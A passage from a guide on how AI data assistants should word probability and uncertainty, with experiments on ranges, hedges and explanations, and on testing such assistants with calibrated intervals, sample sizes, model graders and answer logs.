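For sources without fixed labels, a builder can check each summary against the original. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for medical notes, counts how often a model keeps an expression of uncertainty, weakens it, removes it or adds hedging. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) provides six questions about certainty that a second model can answer, such as whether the summary presents a preliminary finding as an established fact.

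The check has to compare the probability term on each claim with the source's term for that claim, because a search for missing hedges won't catch swapped terms. If a summary swapped "likely" and "very likely" in the cyclone finding, every term from the source would still be there, but two of the claims would have the wrong probability.

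## Wording the answer so that readers understand it

An answer with the right figure, margin and source can still mislead, because readers may misinterpret the wording. A builder has to decide whether to express a probability as a number or a word, give a range or a single value, put a caveat before or after the figure, and use text or a chart. Researchers have tested the first two choices much more than the others.

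### Numbers or probability words

If an assistant calculates a probability of 20% and writes "unlikely", readers must turn the word back into a number, and many won't arrive at 20%. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested whether language models and people attach the same numbers to such words. They asked 19 models, ten times each, what probability each of 11 expressions describes, and compared the results with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

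The models put the probability expressions in the same order as people did and matched them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other expressions higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Few people read "possible" as 37%, because some take it to mean almost no chance and others nearly 50%.

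The mismatch also shows up in pairs of opposites. People's average probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%. When a model calls a side effect "unlikely", the word may therefore mean a higher probability than the patient reading it assumes. The human averages are old, though, and people may use these words differently now.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model uses probability words consistently. They gave the model a number, had it choose a word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. If 70 becomes "likely" and "likely" becomes 75, the error is 5 points. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models had errors above 26 points, worse than the 25 points a model would average by always answering 50. An assistant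 that passes words like "likely" from one model to another can therefore lose much of the information, so it should pass the number instead.

A model's own opinion of a statement can also affect how it converts an uncertainty phrase into a probability. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues studied how models interpret another person's uncertainty. According to Petridis and colleagues' summary, models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they believed the statement it qualified. People do this too, but much less. If a model converts a forecaster's "probably" into a percentage, the result may partly reflect whether the model believes the forecast.

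People often prefer words to numbers and find them more intuitive, which is the main argument for using words. An assistant can give both, as in "unlikely (about 20%)". Adding numbers helped readers interpret the IPCC's terms, though most still misjudged them.

### Single values and ranges

Many scientists and journalists worry that people will stop trusting a figure if it comes with a range. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a vague statement that the figure "could be somewhat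 higher or lower".

Across the four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.24), and the vague statement reduced it by 0.55 (0.35 to 0.74). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who saw the range would trust the number more than a randomly chosen reader who saw only the number about 46% of the time, compared with 50% if the range had no effect. For the vague statement, it would be about 35%. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range and fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the vague statement.

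The third experiment compared more wordings, using a news story about a fall in unemployment:

| Wording | Did readers notice the uncertainty? | Trust in the number |
|---|---|---|
| "an estimated 116,000" | No | No clear change |
| "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" | Yes | No clear change |
| "between 17,000 and 215,000" | Yes | Lower |
| "116,000 (±99,000)" | Yes | Lower |
| 116,000, which "could be somewhat higher or lower" | Yes | Lower |

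In the fourth experiment, the "±" format did not clearly reduce trust, so the case against it is weak. A single value followed by a range did well in both. Writing "estimated" or "around" doesn't reduce trust, but it gives readers no information.

Readers also had trouble judging how wide a range was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width in their second experiment, people's ratings of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. An assistant should therefore explain what the range means for the question, for example by saying that the margin of error is larger than the difference between two years' figures. None of these ranges came with a confidence level, such as 95%, so the experiments don't show how people react to one.

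The BBC experiment used a real article from October 2019, which reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some of the 1,531 participants saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the new figure. They considered the figure slightly less certain than people who saw no range did, but they trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist about as much. The range was also informative because it included the previous figure of 3.8%.

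In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 need hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The effect of the range was similar in most countries but larger in South Korea.

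In a second study of 2,309 people in the UK, showing a range around figures for current or predicted deaths did not measurably reduce trust. It also didn't make people see the figures as more uncertain, so some may have ignored the range. Neither study found that admitting uncertainty increased trust.

Other research has found larger or more mixed effects. Kerr and colleagues cite a COVID-19 study in which people who saw a forecast of deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number. The average effect can also be small because people react in opposite ways. The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes older research on health risks in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

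A related objection is that political opponents can exploit a published margin of error. The fourth experiment by van der Bles and colleagues partly addresses this, because it used figures on migration to the UK, a divisive subject. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less overall, but stating the uncertainty didn't affect them any differently from other people. But the experiment didn't test what happens when a politician quotes only the convenient end of a range.

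Someone could misuse the disagreement over 2025's ranking by writing that scientists "can't even agree which year was warmer". Leaving the disagreement out of the answer wouldn't prevent this, because the datasets are public. The assistant can make its answer harder to quote misleadingly by putting what isn't in doubt next to the disagreement, such as that all eight datasets rank 2025 among the three warmest years.

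### The position of the caveat, and charts

There is little direct evidence on whether a caveat should come before or after the figure. In the main experiments on hedging by language models, the hedge came at the start of the answer, while van der Bles and colleagues put the range straight after the number. None of these studies tested the same caveat in both positions.

A caveat that would change the answer should be in the same sentence as the number, because people often read or copy only one sentence. A range can follow the number, since that order has worked well in tests.

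The evidence on charts is also limited. In focus groups described in the 2019 review, a line graph with a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information. Women with more education were more accepting of it and generally wanted patients to see the interval.

Another type of chart, the quantile dot plot, did better in an experiment on house prices, according to *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). It shows a distribution as a set of equally likely dots, and it made people slow down and think more analytically. In a 25-dot plot of the difference between 2025 and 2023 in Berkeley Earth's data, two dots would be on the side where 2025 was warmer, matching the 8% chance. A builder could offer such a chart alongside the text, but the text should make sense without it, because people may copy the text alone.

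### Lower trust and better judgement

Lower trust is useful only if it helps people reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones. Hedging every answer would reduce trust but wouldn't help readers tell which answers are wrong.

Kim and colleagues tested hedges in an experiment with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but…"). The table shows how often people's final answers were right:

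| Group | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges improved people's accuracy, mostly by making them less likely to accept wrong answers. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. People without the AI still did best on the questions it got wrong, probably because nearly all of them searched the web, while most people with the AI did not.

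The result may not carry over to a more accurate assistant. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. This can still help when half the answers are wrong, because being more sceptical of everything then pays off. An impersonal hedge on a particular answer lowered people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 15 points when it was wrong. If the AI were right 85% of the time and these effects stayed the same, random hedges would lower people's accuracy on the hedged answers by about 8 points:

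0.85 × (−11.7) + 0.15 × 15.2 ≈ −7.7

The same calculation gives a loss of about 2 points for first-person hedges. These are rough estimates from groups of fewer than 100 people, but they show why a hedge should depend on a tested confidence score. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an answer's wording matches the model's confidence. They asked 301 people to judge how likely it was that answers from three older models were correct. With the models' normal explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' token probabilities, which people couldn't see, distinguished them much better, at 0.75 to 0.78.

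The researchers then varied the wording from "I am not sure" to "I am sure" and the length from a single sentence to a long explanation. People were more confident in answers with more confident wording, as intended. They were also more confident in longer answers, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence). Builders shouldn't assume that longer explanations make readers more careful.

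To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. There, participants' judgements of the models were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, though, because most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they did overrule the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

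A warning is more useful if the reader can act on it, for example by opening another dataset or asking an expert. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) takes a similar view, citing earlier work in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. It also cites evidence that an AI's observed accuracy affects people's decisions more than its stated confidence does.

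Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw a different kind of explanation:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
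|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Full reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

The last column, which Palod and colleagues call "false trust", was highest when people saw no explanation, so their figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments increase it. The column for wrong answers gives some support to the narrower claim that one-sided arguments make wrong answers more convincing. The group that saw arguments for and against had the best result on both measures. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point difference between that group and the answer-only group has a 95% margin of error of at least ±14 points and could easily be chance.

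A data assistant could briefly argue against its own answer by adding a sentence such as "Two datasets give the opposite order." Readers can also check a claim like this.

### Which caveats to keep

An answer with every possible caveat would be unreadable. As *U-Lens* (2026) points out, readers of a long answer still have to work out which of its uncertain parts matter for their task, often with little time. The builder can do much of this sorting in advance by asking, for each caveat, whether a reader would reach a different conclusion without it.

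| Place | What belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Anything that changes the answer | The datasets disagree about the rank |
| Next few sentences | The effect size and its margin, the reading of the question, and serious gaps in the data | The ranking covers only complete years |
| Behind a link | Details for someone who wants to check the work | The query, dataset versions and alternative analyses |
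| Nowhere | Warnings that would apply equally to any answer | "AI can make mistakes" |

A general warning about AI may still belong elsewhere in the product, such as on a welcome page. Repeating it under every answer doesn't help readers decide which answers to check, and it resembles the vague statements that reduced trust the most in the experiments.

The answer itself should contain all essential information, so that readers don't need to open a link to find it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a linked source for only about a third of the answers, although they reported using the sources for about two-thirds. One participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when the sources barely support the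 claim.

### Three answers to the 2025 question

Suppose that someone asks in December 2026 whether 2025 was the second or third warmest year on record. A falsely exact answer might be:

> 2025 was the third warmest year on record, at 1.44 °C above pre-industrial levels.

Both the rank and the temperature match Berkeley Earth's data. But the answer doesn't name the dataset, give a margin or mention that other datasets rank the year second.

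Another assistant might hedge so much that the answer is useless:

> Global temperature estimates are somewhat uncertain. The year 2025 may have been one of the warmer years on record, but its exact rank could be somewhat higher or lower. AI-generated information may contain errors, so it's a good idea to consult an expert.

Every sentence is true, but the answer tells the reader less than they already knew, because the question had narrowed the rank to second or third. "Possible" could mean almost any probability, and the answer doesn't explain where the uncertainty comes from.

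An honest answer would be:

> 2025 was the second or third warmest year on record, depending on the dataset. Of the eight datasets that the World Meteorological Organization compared in January 2026, six put it third, behind 2024 and 2023, and two put it second, behind 2024. 2025 and 2023 were nearly tied. In Berkeley Earth's dataset, 2025 was 0.03 °C cooler, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.07 °C cooler to 0.01 °C warmer. The ranking uses the average surface temperature of the whole planet and includes only complete years, so it leaves out 2026. An AI model found these figures and calculated the interval, and a program checked the ranks against the published data. [Sources, calculations and assumptions]

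The experiments support parts of this wording, such as giving a value followed by a range, but nobody has tested the answer as a whole. For someone who wants only a quick reply, the program could show the first sentence and let them expand the rest.

| Clause | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "second or third warmest year on record" | This is as precise as the data allow, and it is still accurate if someone copies only this sentence. |
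| "depending on the dataset" | It gives a specific reason for the uncertainty, unlike "could be somewhat higher or lower". |
| "six put it third… and two put it second" | Readers can see how the datasets split and that none puts 2025 outside the top three. The answer doesn't turn this into "probably third", because the split isn't a probability. |
| "nearly tied" | It tells readers how to interpret the small numbers that follow, since people are poor at judging ranges without context. |
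| "In Berkeley Earth's dataset, 2025 was 0.03 °C cooler" | This is the effect size, with its unit and a single named dataset. |
| "an approximate 95% interval from 0.07 °C cooler to 0.01 °C warmer" | The range follows the value and has a confidence level. "Cooler" and "warmer" make it clear that the order could be reversed. |
| "the average surface temperature of the whole planet" | It states how the assistant interpreted "warmest". |
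| "only complete years, so it leaves out 2026" | It warns readers that the rank may change when the data for 2026 are complete. |
| "An AI model found these figures… and a program checked the ranks" | Readers learn what the AI did and which part of its work the program checked. |
| "Sources, calculations and assumptions" | The link leads to the dataset versions, the gaps in coverage, the assumptions behind the interval, and whether averaging the datasets first gives the same order. |

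## Testing a system before people rely on it

A climate agency that wants to put a data assistant on its website has to test the assistant on the agency's own data, because published accuracy figures come from other databases and often from flawed benchmarks. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, adds that a model with a strong leaderboard score can still fail once a builder connects it to particular data, search tools and safeguards. The agency therefore has to test the finished system, not just the model.

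Official bodies have a particular reason to be careful. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users of the British government assistant thought its answers couldn't be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK.

### What to put in the test

A list of ordinary questions won't show whether the assistant notices missing data or reports honest margins, so the test needs several parts.

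| Part | Example | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | "How did 2025 compare with 2023 in HadCRUT5?" | The number and its unit, and whether the sentence matches the query's output |
| Flawed questions, each paired with a valid one | "How much warmer was 2025 than 2024?", paired with "How much cooler…?" | The share of flawed questions it catches and the share of valid ones it answers |
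| Data with planted gaps, paired with the complete data | A temperature grid without the Arctic | Whether the coverage statement names the gap, and whether it stays silent when there is none |
| Shuffled data | River temperatures in random order | How often the assistant reports a relationship |
| Simulated data | A river with a true trend of 0.15 °C per decade | The interval hit rate and the width of the intervals |

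Two analysts should work out each reference answer separately, since reference answers can be wrong. A program can then check the assistant's number against the reference answer. Comparing the assistant's wording with the query's output catches other mistakes, such as "warmer" where the difference was negative.

The agency also needs enough questions of each type to score the types separately, because a single average can hide differences between them. *Methodological News, June Quarter 2026*, from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, describes a test of two ways to connect a model to statistical tables. One turned the tables into text summaries for the model to search. The other turned them into a network of linked variables and places, which the system could query. The network gave more accurate answers to lookups and rankings, while the summaries covered more of the questions that compared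 or described regions.

As in PremiseSQL, the pairs penalise needless refusals. Test reports also have to give accuracy and the answer rate together. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives an accuracy of 90% and an answer rate of 88% for questions within the assistant's scope. If the 90% covers only the questions the assistant answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer.

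A tester copies the database and creates gaps in the copy, for example by ending a mountain station's records early, deleting a district or making a download fail. An assistant that warns "data may be incomplete" for both the complete and the damaged version should get no credit. Some gaps should be too small to matter, to test whether the assistant exaggerates them.

With shuffled data, an assistant that uses the 5% significance threshold should report a relationship in about five of 100 datasets. Ten or more such reports would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. But shuffling a time series also removes the link between one year and the next, so an assistant that ignores this link would still pass. Simulated data that includes the link can reveal the error.

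### Checking the intervals

This code simulates 40 years of river temperatures:

```
rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
noise = np.zeros(40)
noise[0] = rng.normal(0, 0.375)
for t in range(1, 40):
    noise[t] = 0.6 * noise[t-1] + rng.normal(0, 0.30)
temp = 12 + 0.015 * np.arange(40) + noise
```

The true trend is 0.15 °C per decade, and the departures from it in consecutive years have a correlation of 0.6. The tester creates 200 datasets like this with different random seeds and trends, including some trends of zero. The assistant estimates each trend with a 95% interval, and a program counts how many intervals contain the true value.

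Correct intervals should score about 190 hits, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 3.1

A count below about 184, which is two standard deviations below 190, suggests that the intervals are too narrow. Correct intervals would produce a count that low only about 2% of the time. An assistant that ignored the correlation between years would report about half the correct margin, and its count would be about 135.

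Smaller faults are harder to detect. A set of 200 intervals with a true hit rate of 90% would score below 184 about four times in five, but a set with a true hit rate of 93% would do so only about one time in four. The 200 intervals also have to come from 200 different datasets. If the assistant analysed one unusual dataset 200 times, nearly all its intervals could miss.

An assistant could reach a perfect hit rate by reporting very wide intervals, so the test should score width as well. For a 95% interval, a standard scoring rule adds the width to 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value, and lower scores are better. If the true trend is 0.15 °C per decade, an interval from −0.05 to 0.35 scores 0.40. An interval from 0.16 to 0.20 is much narrower but scores 0.44, because it misses by 0.01.

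*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) also scored both hit rate and width, using rough estimation questions. The models' hit rates often levelled off well below the target, even at higher stated confidence. The models guessed these intervals, so the result may not apply to intervals that a program calculates from data. It is still a good reason not to let the model guess the interval.

### How many questions are enough

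A test score is itself an estimate with a margin of error. If a share p of n questions is right, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Right answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 87% to 93% |

The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small tests. If a system answers all 30 questions correctly, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval starts at 89%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 questions.

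The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, suggests testing with at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. Tests of that size can reveal common faults, but their results have wide margins of error.

Rare failures take far more trials to detect. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the failure rate could still be 1% after 300 trials with no failures. In general, when no trial fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. IMDA's guide gives roughly 10,000 as the number of prompts needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. This is too low, because 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such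 failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

The agency should set the pass mark before it sees any results and apply it to the lower end of the interval. To show that accuracy is at least 90%, the assistant would need to answer 96 of 100 questions correctly, or 372 of 400. Experts should also read every failure because, as IMDA notes, a system that scores 99% can still be dangerous in the other 1% of cases. When Britain's Open Data Institute (ODI) tested chatbots on questions about government services, the models were generally accurate, but some of their answers were significantly wrong.

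### Repeating each question

*One Run Is Not Enough* (Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho, 2026) measured how much a model's answers vary by repeating each request 100 times. The researchers assembled 100 questions from British university courses in statistics and data science, and tested 41 of them on older OpenAI models. Each run could earn one point for finishing, one for a correct answer, and one for code that worked in a different environment. The researchers measured instability as the standard deviation of the scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

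GPT-4o's instability on data preparation was 0 for easy questions, 0.66 for medium ones and 0.81 for hard ones. It reached 0.99 for medium charting questions and 1.00 for hard questions about fitting predictive models. If 1 is the largest spread the scale allows, about half of the runs in those last two groups scored full marks and the rest scored zero. Ni and colleagues compare a single run on such questions to a coin toss.

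Ni and colleagues' method is more useful to the agency than their figures, some of which are based on very few questions. The full set has only one hard question on data preparation, for example. The experiments also date from March to June 2025, and Ni and colleagues don't claim that newer models are as unstable.

Their detailed results also support scoring the number separately from the sentence that interprets it. On one question, the model chose the right statistical test in all 100 runs but calculated it accurately in only 72. It interpreted the result correctly in 82, so at least ten runs combined a correct interpretation with a wrong number. On a charting question, all 100 runs failed the criterion for the axes, so repeating a question can't replace checking the output against reference answers.

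Extra runs can't replace extra questions either. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the test's own questions from accuracy on similar questions outside it. The agency needs the second figure. With n questions and k runs of each, its variance is

(variance between questions + variance between runs / k) / n

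Suppose two assistants are both right 90% of the time, but one fails each question in a tenth of its runs and the other always fails the same tenth of the questions. With 100 questions and ten runs of each, the margin of error is about ±1.9 percentage points for the first assistant and ±5.9 for the second. Treating the 1,000 results as independent would give ±1.9 for both. *evalci* (2026) describes software that avoids this mistake by grouping repeated runs by question, a method taken from earlier work on error bars for model tests.

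A reasonable compromise is to run every question five times, then run the important or unstable ones more often. If the system fails a question in a tenth of runs, there is a 41% chance of seeing at least one failure in five runs and a 96% chance in 30.

### Human and model graders

A program can check a number, but someone has to judge whether a coverage statement is adequate. Expert time is expensive, so many testers use a language model to grade these statements. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

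Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose that a person and a model each mark 90 of 100 answers as right, and that their grades match on 88. If both had assigned those grades at random, they would still match on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the model caught only four of the ten answers that the person marked as wrong.

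In practice, model graders vary widely in how closely they agree with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which models agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. In one of these studies, the model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the kappa between the model and the experts' combined grades was 0.77 to 0.84, about the same as between individual experts.

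This check should use a sample of the assistant's own answers. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested graders on humanitarian situation reports. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement with a human grader, measured by kappa, was 0.76 for reports written by professionals and 0.47 for machine-written ones, with 50 items of each kind.

Detailed grading notes may help. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a model graded each required element of an answer separately, and its kappa with a human was 0.84 to 0.92. This is somewhat flattering, because the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement. For the question about 2025, the notes could be:

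- Does the answer give both ranks, or name the dataset behind the one it gives?
- Does it put 2024 first?
- Does it give the difference from 2023 in degrees, with a margin and its level?
- Does it state that the ranking covers only complete years?

Even a fairly good grader can distort the overall score. If a grader accepts 98% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, an assistant that is right 85% of the time will score about 89%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe how to correct this with a sample that humans have also graded. A standard correction is

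true share right = (graded share right − b) / (a − b)

where a is the share of right answers the grader accepts and b the share of wrong ones. Here it gives (0.893 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.85.

The correction depends on enough wrong answers in the human-graded sample. If the sample has only 15 and the grader accepted six of them, the 95% interval for b runs from 20% to 64%, and the corrected accuracy could be from about 74% to 89%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against assuming that a correction based on one model's answers will work for another's.

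Model graders tend to prefer longer and more confident answers, so they might prefer a falsely exact answer to an honest one. In Arawjo's simulations, uncorrected grades led to false findings, and for many measures of agreement with humans, this risk was highest when agreement was nearly perfect.

### What official guidance covers

ABS has a framework for testing these systems. An expert designs scenarios, a language model turns them into questions and reference answers, and a second model grades the system's replies. This saves work, but the models that write the reference answers, answer the questions and grade the replies could all make the same mistake. The framework's stated criteria include accuracy, clarity, tone, cost and toxic content, but not margins of error or gaps in data. An agency that adopted it would have to add those criteria.

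British guidance is less developed. In *Introducing the AI Group*, the Government Statistical Service lists the scientific testing of AI among the gaps it wants to fill. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) reports that producers of official statistics still use AI mainly for research, testing and administrative support.

### Retesting and logs

A test result applies only to the version tested. IMDA recommends repeating the tests after a significant change, such as a new model or prompt, and running a smaller set at regular intervals. Even a change in style can matter. When ODI's researchers made chatbots answer more concisely, the chatbots became less factually accurate.

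The old and new versions should answer the same questions, so the agency can see which answers changed. For example, the score might rise from 90 to 92 out of 100 because five answers became right and three became wrong. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 73% of the time, so the gain is weak evidence of improvement. The three new errors still deserve a close look, because one could be serious.

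New data can change the reference answers too, including the rank of 2025 once the data for 2026 are complete. Each reference answer therefore needs a record of the data edition it came from and a query that can recalculate it.

After launch, people will dispute some answers, and the agency has to be able to show where they came from. Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and official statistics*, warn that the difficulty of tracing AI output back to its inputs threatens trust in official statistics. A log entry for each answer could look like this:

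```
question:   Was 2025 the second or third warmest year?
asked:      5 December 2026, 10:42 UTC
model:      name, version, settings and full prompt
data:       ERA5 monthly means, archived copy 2026-12-04
code:       full script, with library versions and seed
output:     2024, 2023, 2025 (warmest first)
checks:     12 months in every year: passed
answer:     the exact text shown to the user
```

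The log has to store the original script because the model may write a different one if asked again. An outsider who reruns the stored script on the archived data should get the same output. Health questions can contain personal details, so the agency may need to remove these before it shares a log entry.

DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, requires a quality-assurance log for each of its statistical publications, and its staff consult earlier error logs when they write the checklist. A data assistant's developers could similarly turn every confirmed error into a new test question.

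### Questions the builders didn't think of

Developers tend to write questions that suit their own system, using the database's terms and assuming its definitions. More than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat about 26,000 questions in two pilots. In the first pilot, some users phrased their questions in ways the assistant couldn't answer with confidence, and the developers then let it ask users to clarify.

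A test score also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose an assistant gets 95% of lookups and 60% of trend questions right. It will score 91.5% on a test with 90% lookups and 10% trend questions, but its accuracy in use will be 81% if the public asks 60% lookups and 40% trend questions. After a pilot, the agency can reweight the scores to match the mix of questions people asked.

Outsiders can write some of the questions, and the agency should keep part of the set secret so that the builders can't tune the assistant to it. Two teams working separately can also give a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure the test misses. If one team finds 20 kinds, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 of these, so about five remain undiscovered. That estimate is probably too low, because teams with similar backgrounds tend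 to overlook the same things.

Once the assistant is public, experts can check a random sample of its answers each month to estimate the error rate for the questions people actually ask. The experts have to work out each answer from the data themselves, because they may accept the assistant's assumptions if they start from its query.
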